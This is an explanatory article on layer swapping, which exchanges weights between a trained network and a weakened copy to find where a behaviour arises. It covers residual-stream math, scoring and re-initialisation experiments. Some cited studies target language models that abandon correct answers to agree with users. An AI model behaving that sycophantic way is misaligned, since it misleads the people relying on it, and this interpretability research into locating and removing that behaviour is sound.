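# Swapping layers between a trained network and a weakened copy to locate where a behaviour is produced

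## Layers, the residual stream and weakened copies

Layer swapping is an interpretability technique for locating where a neural network produces a behaviour. It uses two networks with the same architecture: a trained network that shows the behaviour and a weakened copy that shows less of it or none. Researchers exchange one or more layers between them to make hybrid networks. If moving the layer at a certain depth also moves the behaviour, the layer at that depth helps cause it. Researchers have applied the technique to image classifiers since at least 2019. In 2025 and 2026, they also applied it to language models to study where a newly learned fact or a habit of agreeing with the user comes from.

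### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results the calculation produces for a particular input. An experimenter can swap weights, which replaces part of the calculation and recomputes everything after it, or swap activations, which overwrites an intermediate result with one from another run.

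Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and an embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Some papers instead call each part a layer. The attention part has several heads, each of which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

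A transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it:

z_l = z_(l-1) + f_l(z_(l-1))

Here z_l is the vector at one token position after layer l, and f_l is everything that layer l computes (strictly, the attention part of f_l also takes in the vectors at earlier positions). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. In their usage a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result. Following the rule back to the embedding z_0 gives the last vector as a sum:

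z_L = z_0 + f_1(z_0) + f_2(z_1) + … + f_L(z_(L-1))

Whatever a layer writes stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so layer 20 can directly read what layer 3 wrote. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) therefore treats the stream as a shared channel between distant layers.

Each term in the sum cannot be credited to its own layer alone, because every f_l reads a stream that all the earlier layers have shaped. Suppose an experimenter puts the trained layer k into the weakened copy. Nothing changes up to layer k-1. Layer k then applies trained weights to an input that the weakened copy produced, and every layer after it reads an altered stream. The effect on the output is the change in layer k's term plus the changes this causes in all the later terms. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) gives this dependence of each layer on all the layers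 beneath it as the reason it is hard to study a layer in isolation.

### The question, and reasons for asking it

Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Zhang and colleagues number theirs by epoch (one pass through the training data), so checkpoint-0 holds the random weights from before the network has seen any data. A language model's first and longest training phase is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The checkpoint at the end of this phase is the base model. The later stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, an automatic check or another model scores them, and the weights shift so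 that high-scoring answers become more likely.

When a model behaves differently after one of these stages, the cause must lie in the weights that changed. These are usually spread across every depth of the network, and test scores do little to show which ones are responsible. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, compared base, supervised and reinforcement-learning checkpoints in three families of models that answer questions about images. Average benchmark accuracy rose from stage to stage, but separate measures of vision and of text-only reasoning did not rise steadily, so the benchmarks did not show what reinforcement learning had improved. They learned more by freezing a third of the layers at a time during reinforcement learning. Freezing the middle or the last third removed most of the gain, while freezing the first third removed much less.

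A component that only collects and amplifies what earlier components wrote can look decisive in the activations, even though it isn't the source of the signal. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) swaps weights to distinguish sources from such relays, and uses the resulting scores to decide which parts of several specialised models to favour when merging them into one.

Where an unwanted behaviour is produced affects how it can be removed. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) study models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, and ask whether post-training creates the components responsible or only adjusts ones formed in pretraining. They found that about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing such a hint, were enough to bring out the behaviour in a base model's chat format. If that is right, removing flattery from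 the fine-tuning data would probably not prevent the behaviour, and a remedy would have to act on the components that produce it.

### Four ways to obtain a weakened copy

Swapping layers locates the differences between two networks, not every layer the behaviour depends on. A layer that parses the user's question may be necessary for agreeing with the user, but swapping it has no effect if its weights are the same in both networks. The choice of weakened copy therefore determines what the experiment can find, and Sun and colleagues accordingly describe the "source" they look for as relative to the pair.

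The simplest weakened copy is an earlier checkpoint of the same network. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the training between them. Zhang and colleagues go back as far as checkpoint-0, so their comparison covers all of training. Gupta and colleagues cover a much shorter stretch of training in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two model families with published intermediate checkpoints. They pair the final reinforcement-learning checkpoint with the one just before it, which came out of direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer). Any change in behaviour between those two checkpoints must therefore come from the reinforcement-learning stage.

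The base model is also an earlier checkpoint, but it deserves separate treatment because post-training changes the conversation format, the tone, the handling of instructions and often the stock of facts all at once. Sun and colleagues, who pair a base model with a fine-tuned one, explicitly do not assume that the two differ only in the capability under study. The chat format is a particular problem. Gupta and colleagues found that four of six base models answer very few questions correctly in it, which leaves them few correct answers to abandon. In that format, post-training seemed to make four models more easily swayed, but when the questions were put as plain text, the increase vanished or reversed in three of the four. In such a case, a layer swap scored on the gap between the two models in chat format would partly locate the ability to read a chat template.

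A cleaner contrast comes from training a twin that differs in one respect. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, studied where a model stores newly learned facts about films and actors. A fine-tuned model differs from its base model both in the facts it has learned and in its familiarity with that sort of sentence. They therefore trained a second model on text of the same form that lacked those facts, so that the twins differ, as nearly as possible, only in the facts. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, varied the reward instead. They trained several programming models by reinforcement learning from the same supervised checkpoint and on the same tasks, and changed only how large the test inputs were that a program had to pass. Lenient rewards led to more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit. Zheng and colleagues also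 say that such a comparison needs a common starting point, one interpretable difference, and everything else in training held fixed. The drawback is that someone has to run the training twice. Even then, the runs differ in chance events, such as which answers the model happened to sample, so some of the difference between the twins is noise.

The last option needs no training at all. One can edit the behaviour out. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, compared activations from cases where a model gave up a correct answer under pushback with activations from cases where it held firm, and took the average difference as a direction d in the residual stream. Scaled to length one, d can be removed from the stream by

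z ← z − (z·d) d

and they applied this at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, the rate of giving up correct answers fell by 4.8 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the original rate. The same operation on a smaller model, with a direction that had failed their validation test, had no detectable effect, which speaks against general damage as the explanation. An edited copy isolates exactly what the editor removed. But here about three quarters of the behaviour survived, and the confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.2 to 8.3 points. That is not much of a gap to divide among the layers of a network.

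### Shared coordinates

A weight swap presupposes that both networks use the same internal coordinates, and nothing in the architecture guarantees this. Let Q be a rotation of the residual stream. Replace every layer f_l with one that undoes the rotation, computes f_l, and rotates the result:

g_l(z) = Q f_l(Q^T z)

Suppose each layer f_l of a network is replaced by Q f_l(Q^T z), where Q is a rotation and z is the layer's input, and the embedding and unembedding are rotated to match. By the update rule, the new network's stream is Q z_l at every depth, where z_l is the original stream after layer l, and its outputs are identical to the original's. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. If layer k alone is moved from the rotated network into the original, the hybrid computes z_(k-1) + Q f_k(Q^T z_(k-1)) at that layer. Layer k then reads from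 the wrong directions and writes into directions that later layers use for other information. The swap therefore degrades the output, even though the two networks behaved identically and there was no difference to locate.

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that, besides rotation, one can reorder the neurons in a feed-forward part, or the heads in an attention part, without changing what the network computes. Networks trained from different random starts end up with different arrangements. Theus and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style language models from scratch and mixed their weights in varying proportions. At the worst proportion, the prediction loss was 4.35 above the level expected from the two originals. When they first aligned the two models' neurons, heads and residual streams, the excess was 0.41.

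McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different random starts. The rotation that best mapped one copy's activations onto another's was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. McCann then used a dictionary of features learned from one copy's activations to reconstruct another's. In most of the network, the reconstruction was less accurate than always guessing the average activation, but after the rotation the same dictionary recovered 85 to 99 percent of the variance. McCann did not swap layers, but a layer reads the stream through fixed matrices much as the dictionary does, so there is little reason to expect a swapped layer to do better.

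Starting both networks from the same weights removes most of the difficulty. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image networks from the same weights with the data in different random orders, then measured how much the error rose when they mixed the two networks' weights. According to *Model Merging* (2026), the error rises little for standard vision models once the shared part of training has gone beyond an early point. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports that copies branching from the same pretrained weights also stay compatible. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) came closest to a layer swap in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, where they joined the early layers of one such branch to the late layers of another and found that the late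 layers could still use the early layers' output. The programming twins of Zheng and colleagues offer similar evidence for large language models. Mixing the weights of two 32-billion-parameter twins moved the behaviour smoothly from one to the other and left the share of solved problems nearly unchanged, which would be hard to explain if the twins' coordinates no longer matched.

Layers from the same training run can still be incompatible. McCann also compared two checkpoints from a single Pythia run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000, and the dictionary from one failed on the other until a rotation corrected it. The fitted rotation was about half as far from no rotation as the one between separate runs. Very early checkpoints are therefore riskier to use than late ones, and if a swap merely breaks the hybrid, researchers should suspect a mismatch before concluding that the layer matters. Gupta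 and colleagues guard against the opposite error, misreading a swap that has no effect, by including a transplant that does change behaviour.

A trained connecting layer can repair a mismatch between networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), such a layer let networks from different random starts work together. But the layer has weights of its own, and some of the hybrid's behaviour may come from them. Aligning networks without such training raises a different doubt, because differences between them can remain. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) aligned five independently trained digit classifiers and could then tell from the outputs which network had supplied a transplanted final classifier, in all 20 pairings. They add that detecting such a difference does not show that one could move it into another network and have it keep working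 there.

### Circular answers from edited copies

Edited copies have no coordinate problem, because their unedited weights are identical to the original's. But the results can be circular, because a swap can only identify layers that the editor chose to change. If the editor changed layers 10 to 12, swapping any other layer replaces its weights with identical ones, so the effect is exactly zero whatever that layer contributes to the behaviour.

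Swapping layers can miss a layer's role in a behaviour if the weakened copy was damaged elsewhere. McCann analysed a two-layer transformer that tracks how deeply brackets are nested, and found the head that counts depth in the first layer. McCann then made a decoy by leaving both layers alone and blurring the output matrix that converts the final vector into a depth, which made the answers badly wrong. Because the two networks have identical layers, exchanging either layer between them would change nothing, and one might wrongly conclude that neither layer is involved in counting. McCann used the decoy to check that a set of measurements could tell a network with a known defect from the intact one. A layer swap can be tested in the same way, by checking whether it locates an edit whose place is known.

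Spreading the edit over all layers helps only in part. Aamir and Bin Adil remove their direction, d, from the activations while the model runs, so both versions have identical weights and swapping them would change nothing. One could instead build the removal into the weights by deleting the component along d from everything each layer writes. Restoring one layer would then show how much that layer's writing along d matters, but not how the model produces the parts of the behaviour that do not pass through d, which were the larger part in their experiment.

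A successful edit also does not show where the behaviour was originally located. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work which found that edits at many different layers of a language model can change the same stored fact. An edit that works at layer 12 might also have worked at layer 5, and a swap performed afterwards would then have pointed to layer 5 just as clearly.

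## How a layer swap is run and scored

If two networks share their coordinates, each hybrid of them can be described by a string s with one digit per layer. The digit is 1 if the layer comes from the trained network and 0 if it comes from the weakened copy. In a four-layer network, 0100 is the weakened copy with layer 2 from the trained network, and 1011 is the trained network with layer 2 from the weakened copy. B(s) is the amount of the behaviour that hybrid s shows, for instance the share of prompts on which it abandons a correct answer. B(none) is the value for the weakened copy (all zeros), and B(all) is the value for the trained network (all ones).

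### Running the swaps

A full set of single-layer swaps goes as follows:

1. Decide which network supplies the parts outside the layers: the embedding table, the unembedding matrix and the final normalisation, which rescales the last vector.
2. Choose the prompts and a measure of the behaviour, and find B(none) and B(all) on those prompts.
3. Test the swapping code on hybrids whose behaviour is predictable.
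4. Copy one trained layer into the weakened copy, measure B, undo the change, and go on to the next layer.
5. Copy one weakened layer into the trained network, and go through the layers in the same way.
6. Repeat some of the exchanges as sham swaps, which are similar in size but carry none of the studied difference.

The parts outside the layers can account for some of the behaviour gap. If every hybrid uses the weakened copy's embedding and unembedding, the hybrid with all the trained layers (the string of ones) still differs slightly from the trained network, so B(all) should be measured on that hybrid rather than on the trained network itself. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used the trained network's final normalisation and unembedding throughout, then repeated the analysis with the base model's.

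The experimenter also has to specify which weights belong to the swapped unit. Sun and colleagues, who swap single attention heads, move only two of a head's four matrices, because in many models several heads share the other two. It is easy to move slightly different sets of weights when inserting a unit and when removing it. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, studied fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When they inserted one group of attention weights, they moved all of its bias terms (constants added to a result), but when they removed the group, they left one bias in place. They found that the biases contributed a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy to the insertion result on one task.

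To test the code, Zhou copied a model's own activations back into itself and got exactly the original outputs. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Laubrock also checked the extreme cases, where all the layers come from one checkpoint, and in 15 of 16 the score was within 0.05 of the unmodified network's. Laubrock then measured how well each hybrid predicted ordinary text, because a hybrid that can no longer do this has lost much more than the behaviour under study.

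### Insertion and removal scores

Both scores divide the effect of a swap by the whole gap between the two networks:

insertion score of layer l = [B(only l trained) − B(none)] / [B(all) − B(none)]

removal score of layer l = [B(all) − B(all but l trained)] / [B(all) − B(none)]

A score of 0 means the swap did not change the behaviour, and 1 means it moved the behaviour across the whole gap between the two networks, in either direction. Dividing by the gap also cancels its sign, so the formulas still work if the trained network has the lower value of B.

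A high insertion score shows that the trained layer is sufficient to produce the behaviour in the weakened copy, and a high removal score shows that the layer is necessary for the behaviour in the trained network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) draws the same distinction for activation patching, which usually copies activations between two runs of one model on different prompts. The paper stresses that neither result implies the other.

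For a network with L layers, swapping one layer at a time in both directions takes 2L + 2 runs over the prompts: L insertions, L removals and the two endpoints. A 32-layer network needs 66 runs. Swapping pairs of layers adds L(L−1)/2 runs in each direction, which is 496 per direction for 32 layers. There are 2^L possible hybrids, or about 4.3 billion for 32 layers, which is too many to measure.

Computing time also rises quickly as the swapped units get smaller. Sun and colleagues needed about 20 days on three graphics cards to swap the feed-forward neurons of a 13-billion-parameter model one by one. An approximation based on gradients (how fast the measure changes as each weight changes) took 28 seconds. Only about half of its top 1,000 neurons were also in the top 1,000 found by real swaps, so the researchers use the approximation to pick candidates and then test those with real swaps.

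Experimenters often swap a band of neighbouring layers together instead of going through all the pairs. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. When they patched the feed-forward parts of 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of patching those layers singly. They recommend trying single layers first and treating a band's result as the joint effect of all its layers.

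Without a baseline, it is hard to say how high a score must be to count as localisation. On a chart-recognition task, Liao and colleagues inserted one group of fine-tuned attention weights into the pretrained network and recovered 75 percent of the improvement in prediction loss. As a baseline, random selections of the same number of fine-tuned weights from the same layers recovered about 56 percent.

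### A two-layer example

Suppose a network has two layers, B(none) = 0.10 and B(all) = 0.90. Two mixed hybrids remain, 10 and 01. Suppose also that they behave alike. There are three simple possibilities:

| How the layers combine | B(10) and B(01) | Insertion score of each layer | Removal score of each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both layers needed | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
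| Either layer enough | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

In the additive version, inserting layer 1 gives a score of (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.5. Removing it leaves hybrid 01, so the removal score is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.80 = 0.5. If both layers are needed, inserting one scores 0 and removing one scores 1. If either layer is enough, inserting one scores 1, and removing one scores 0 because the other still produces the behaviour.

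A layer's insertion and removal scores agree only in the additive version. With two layers, removing layer 1 produces the same network as inserting layer 2, so the removal score of layer 1 is always 1 minus the insertion score of layer 2. A layer's insertion and removal scores are therefore equal exactly when the two layers' insertion scores add up to 1. Any difference between that sum and 1 is an interaction, which a later section covers for networks of any depth.

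Running swaps in only one direction can give the wrong answer. In the second version, insertions alone would suggest that neither layer is involved, and removals alone would suggest the same in the third. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as AND and OR gates. They expect the AND pattern where a later component depends on an earlier one, and the OR pattern where components duplicate each other. Real backups usually compensate for only part of a loss, so a removal would still show some effect. In one study they cite, backup components compensated for about 70 percent of what was lost.

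Measurements on real networks come close to all three versions. Zhou cut each network into an early and a late band, which gives the same four combinations as the two-layer example. At the first token where the trained network and the base model disagree, Zhou measured the logit (the score a model gives a possible next token) of the trained network's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's preferred token. For OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, putting the late band into the base model raised this difference by 3.43 on mathematics prompts, and removing the band from OpenMath2 lowered it by 3.28, so the effects of the two bands were very nearly additive. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, inserting the late band raised the difference by 0.76 on average, while removing it lowered the difference by 2.44. This result lies between the additive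 version and the one in which both layers are needed.

Liao and colleagues' chart task looks like the third version, though they swapped types of weights across the last six layers instead of whole layers. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.136 to 0.985. Putting only the fine-tuned attention weights into the pretrained network raised its accuracy to 0.822, an insertion score of 0.81. The feed-forward weights alone had an insertion score of 0.99. Returning the attention weights to their pretrained values did not lower the fine-tuned network's accuracy, and returning the feed-forward weights lowered it by 1.4 points. Liao and colleagues had predicted that attention weights whose removal lowered accuracy so little would recover at most a quarter of the gain, but they recovered more in all five settings tested. On the hardest task, recognising aircraft models, the attention weights had an insertion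 score of 0.43 and a removal score of about 0.14, so the overlap was only partial there.

### Three kinds of swap

The procedure above uses weight swaps, in which the hybrid recomputes everything after the exchanged layer. An experimenter can also copy activations from one network into the other. An output patch replaces what one layer or component adds to the residual stream, and a state patch replaces the whole stream at one depth.

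Let w_k and t_k be the streams after layer k when the unmodified weakened copy and the unmodified trained network read the same text, and let f_k be the trained layer k. Inserting at layer k then gives the following stream after that layer:

weight swap: w_(k-1) + f_k(w_(k-1))

output patch: w_(k-1) + f_k(t_(k-1))

state patch: t_(k-1) + f_k(t_(k-1)) = t_k

In all three cases the weakened copy's own later layers then process the result. For a removal, the two networks change places.

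A weight swap leaves the layer's input unchanged. An output patch keeps the rest of the stream but fixes the layer's contribution at a value that depends partly on earlier trained layers. A state patch discards everything the weakened copy computed up to that depth, so it tests whether the trained network's state there is enough for the later layers to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show where that state came from, which a later section covers.

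Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how the results can differ. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the trained network has both the head and the neuron and the weakened copy has neither, a weight swap of the second layer fails because the new neuron never receives "Nobel". An output patch of the second layer succeeds because it copies the neuron's output, which already raises the score of "Prize". A state patch after the first layer fails because it supplies "Nobel" to a second layer that has no neuron to respond to it. Someone using only the output patch would identify the second layer and miss the first, while weight swaps in the removal direction would find both.

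Laubrock points out that a state patch overwriting the stream after layer k at every token position gives the same result as a weight swap of a whole band, in which the embedding and the first k layers come from the other network. This hybrid has the string 11…100…0. The equivalence fails if the experimenter patches only some positions, because later layers can still read the weakened copy's vectors at the others.

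Weight swaps are also more practical than activation patches for studying behaviours that unfold over a long answer, because the hybrid is an ordinary network that can generate its own text. A patch needs activations from the other network run on the same text, but two networks that behave differently soon generate different texts. Zhou avoids this problem by comparing the models at their first disagreement, where the preceding text is still identical.

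### Choosing the measure

The same network can look additive on one measure and strongly interacting on another. Take a question with two possible answers, and let d be the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other. If the model considers only these two answers, it gives the first a probability of

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose d is −5 in the weakened copy and each of three trained layers adds 2, regardless of the other layers. The trained network then has d = 1 and ranks the first answer higher.

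| Measure | No trained layers | One | Two | All three | Insertion score | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| First answer chosen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The layers contribute equally and independently, but only the logit difference shows this. When the score is which answer the network chooses, all three layers seem necessary and none seems to have any effect alone. If d starts at −1 instead, the trained network ends at 5, so any single layer is enough to change the answer, and removing one makes no difference. Averaging over many questions makes the change more gradual, because different questions cross the threshold at different points, but it doesn't remove the distortion. For the same reason, patching a band of layers together can have a larger effect than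 the sum of the effects of its individual layers. The ratios of 1.4 to 1.75 that Zhang and Nanda found were for probability, but there was usually an excess on the logit difference too, so the choice of scale probably doesn't fully explain it.

In 2023, when published work still used both probability and logit difference, Zhang and Nanda argued against scoring by probability. They patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One head was already known to make the right name less likely. In the altered prompt, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The head lowered it by 0.022, just short of the threshold for detection. They did detect its effect with the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Similarly, in a layer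 swap, if the weakened copy almost never shows the behaviour, inserting a trained layer that suppresses it will appear to do nothing.

Accuracy can also hide an effect when it is close to its maximum. On the chart task, returning the attention weights to their pretrained values left accuracy at 0.985, but the average margin of the right answer over its nearest rival fell from 7.6 to 6.1. Those weights were therefore contributing, though not enough to change which answer scored highest. The small effect of removing them was not purely due to accuracy counting each answer as right or wrong, since prediction loss, which is continuous, showed no clear increase either. Insertion scores also depended on the measure. Across the five settings, the attention weights recovered 43 to 87 percent of the gain in accuracy but only 23 to 28 percent of the gain in margin. Any claim that a set of weights "carries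 80 percent of the behaviour" therefore needs to name the measure.

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference when the measures disagree, but they warn that it can give a false positive. A patch that simply damages the model pushes the logit difference towards 0, where neither answer is favoured. In the three-layer example, a swap that broke the hybrid completely could move d from −5 to 0 and get an insertion score of 5/6. They therefore advise looking at each answer's score separately.

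Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, patch between prompts within a single model, but their safeguard would also suit layer swaps. They count a changed answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30 after patching. Under this rule, patching in a random vector changed the answer in only about 2 percent of cases. Besides the rate of changed answers, they report a graded score based on the logit difference. A hybrid that gives the two answers roughly equal probability can still pass the rule, so performance on an unrelated task is also worth checking.

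Accuracy or a rate is still the right final result to report, because people usually care about whether the model gives in to the user or answers correctly. But using it to divide credit among layers causes problems.

### Small gaps and scores outside the range

Dividing by a small gap magnifies noise. Suppose the measured effect of a swap is uncertain by 5 percentage points either way. If the two networks differ by 80 points, the score is uncertain by about 0.06. The edit by Aamir and Bin Adil described earlier produced a gap of 4.8 points, so the same error would make the score uncertain by more than 1. Testing every hybrid on the same prompts reduces this noise, because differences in prompt difficulty then largely cancel. Liao and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by using the same resample of test examples for all the networks they compare.

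The score also depends on whether the experimenter averages or divides first. Sun and colleagues divide by the gap for each input separately and then take the mean. If two inputs have gaps of 0.80 and 0.02, and a swap raises the measure by 0.04 on both, the separate scores are 0.05 and 2. Their mean is about 1.03, which looks like full recovery. Averaging first gives 0.04 / 0.41, or about 0.10. When dividing first, inputs on which the two networks barely differ can dominate the result unless the experimenter sets a minimum gap.

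The formulas do not limit scores to the range 0 to 1, and some measured scores fall outside it. Laubrock tested whether models can tell human-written from AI-written text, using a measure on which 0 is chance and negative values mean the model ranks the texts in the wrong order. On textbook summaries, the value for Apertus, an open model, was 0.43 for the base version and −0.04 for the supervised fine-tuned version. Putting only the first fine-tuned layer (and the embedding) into the base model raised its value to 0.73, an insertion score of −0.64. Putting in the first eight fine-tuned layers lowered it to −0.50, an insertion score of nearly 2.

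Such results could mean that a fine-tuned layer has a different effect when the later layers don't compensate for it, or that the hybrid is slightly disturbed and the small gap magnifies the disturbance. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same checkpoints on judging whether factual statements are true, a task that fine-tuning had changed little. They all stayed within 0.02 of the range between the two originals. But the models did well on that task, while their judgements of the summaries were close to chance, where a small disturbance can reorder the texts. Laubrock says the right control would have been another near-chance judgement that fine-tuning left unchanged, and that nobody ran it. It is safest to publish the raw values of B beside the scores. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 would lose real information. For example, when Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns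 of three layers between two Tulu checkpoints, the behaviour moved away from the donor's, with a score of −0.29.

### A difference, not the whole machinery

A swap cannot detect layers that are identical in both networks. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned only the last six layers of CLIP's image network, so every earlier layer would score 0 on the chart task, although the model could not recognise a chart without them. Even in the fine-tuned layers, the attention weights under study changed by an average of about 1 percent of their size. The swap measures only the effect of that change, because every hybrid keeps what the two networks' weights have in common.

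Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about prompts. If an experimenter patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the results show which components handle the person. Components that establish that the answer is a country work the same way in both runs, so the experiment cannot detect them.

A trained network and its weakened copy may share most of the mechanism behind a behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examined how a base model and three fine-tuned versions of it keep track of which object is where in a described scene. The base model's circuit for this was still present in the fine-tuned models and did the same job, with some additional components. Copying activations between the models showed that fine-tuning had improved the circuit. Layer swaps between the base model and a fine-tuned version would mostly find the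 places where fine-tuning strengthened it. To find the rest of the circuit, an experimenter would have to disable layers within one network or choose a weakened copy that lacks the circuit.

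## Resetting one layer to its starting weights

Zhang and colleagues took trained image classifiers and returned one layer at a time to the weights it had before training, leaving every other layer alone. They call this re-initialisation:

(θ_1^T, …, θ_d^T, …, θ_D^T) → (θ_1^T, …, θ_d^0, …, θ_D^T)

Here θ_d^T denotes the weights of layer d at the end of training, and θ_d^0 denotes the same layer's weights at checkpoint-0. Restoring the layer to a later checkpoint instead shows how early in training its weights became good enough for the finished network. A second operation, re-randomisation, replaces the layer's weights with new random values drawn from the same distribution as the starting weights. Neither operation involves retraining.

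Both are removals, written as the string 1…101…1. Zhang and colleagues did not test insertions, and they would probably have learned little from them, since a network with one trained layer among random ones would almost certainly perform at chance.

### Critical and ambient layers

Zhang and colleagues began with a network that had three layers of 256 neurons plus an output layer and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Re-randomising any layer reduced it to guessing, which is right about one time in ten. Re-initialisation gave a very different result. The first layer was highly sensitive, but any one of the later layers could go back to its starting weights with little or no loss. Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting it clearly damages accuracy, and ambient if it does not. (The 2022 journal version says "robust" instead of "ambient".)

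VGG networks, which are deeper image classifiers, had more critical layers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but these were again towards the input. ResNets are built from blocks that add their output to their input, as transformer layers do, and the blocks are grouped into several stages. Their critical blocks were instead spread through the network, typically at the start of each stage, where the image representation changes shape and the block cannot simply pass its input along.

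The number of critical layers also depends on the network's size and the difficulty of the task. In the digit classifiers, the later layers became more robust as the layers got wider. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, many blocks that would have been ambient in a larger model were critical in the 18-layer ResNet. A layer that is critical in one network may therefore not be critical at the same depth in another network or on another task.

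Giving an ambient block random weights can reduce accuracy only slightly. In a related experiment on CIFAR10, a ResNet with two stages of four blocks had an accuracy of 91.05 percent. Randomizing the weights of one randomly chosen block lowered this to 89.45 percent, and doing this to one block in each stage lowered it to 87.70 percent. If an untrained network scores 10 percent, the removal scores are about 0.02 and 0.04.

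### Why two resets are better than one

The starting weights and the fresh ones come from the same distribution, and neither contains information about the training images. But the rest of the network was trained alongside a layer that began with the starting weights, not the fresh ones. Comparing the two resets therefore separates what training changed in the layer from how well the layer fits with its neighbours.

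| Starting weights restored | Fresh weights drawn | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmful | The other layers rely on this layer's particular random weights, but not on what training changed |
| Harmless | Harmless | The layer adds little that the network needs |
| Harmful | Harmful | The other layers rely on what training changed |

The later layers of the digit classifier belong in the top row. The network needs these layers, but it can use them with their starting weights. Fresh random weights fail because, as described earlier for networks from different random starts, the layer writes into directions that later layers are not fitted to read. It takes both tests to see this, since re-randomising alone would have made every layer look essential and re-initialising alone might have made these layers look unused.

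Most ambient blocks in ResNets tolerate fresh random weights as well as their starting weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the input a block passes along is larger than what the block adds to it, so random additions do little harm. The final classifying layer has no skip connection, and it tolerated its starting weights but not fresh random ones.

The control is weaker for critical layers. If both resets are harmful, the layer may have learned something important, or it may only have changed together with its neighbours, which now depend on its new weights. Also, as long as the trained weights still resemble their starting values, re-randomising the layer moves it further on average than resetting it to those values, and this larger distance could cause some of the extra harm.

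### Weights that moved far

The layers that moved furthest in training were not consistently the critical ones. Zhang and colleagues measured each layer's movement as the root-mean-square change over all its weights and as the largest change in any single weight. In the digit classifiers, neither measure had an obvious relation to whether a layer was critical. In a 16-layer VGG network, resetting the last layers did no harm, even though some of their weights had changed a great deal. The root-mean-square change did match which layers were critical in that network, and weakly in a 50-layer ResNet.

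A change in weights matters only if it changes what the layer computes on the inputs it actually receives. Suppose a neuron computes w·x, and training adds a multiple of some vector u to w:

(w + cu)·x = w·x + c(u·x)

If the inputs have no component along u, then u·x = 0 and the neuron's output stays the same however large c becomes. Undoing a change that does affect the output may still be harmless if other layers have learned the same thing, or if the right answer scores far enough above the others.

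Resetting several layers together gives some evidence of such overlap. In a digit classifier with five layers of 256 neurons, every layer after the first was ambient by itself, but resetting all of them at once did serious damage. Resetting every other layer did much less, and up to about half of the layers could be reset together if they were chosen well. This affects Zhang and colleagues' attempt to explain why large networks generalise well to new images. Weights that can return to their random starting values without loss add nothing to a network's effective complexity, but that complexity can't be estimated by testing layers one at a time and adding up the ambient ones.

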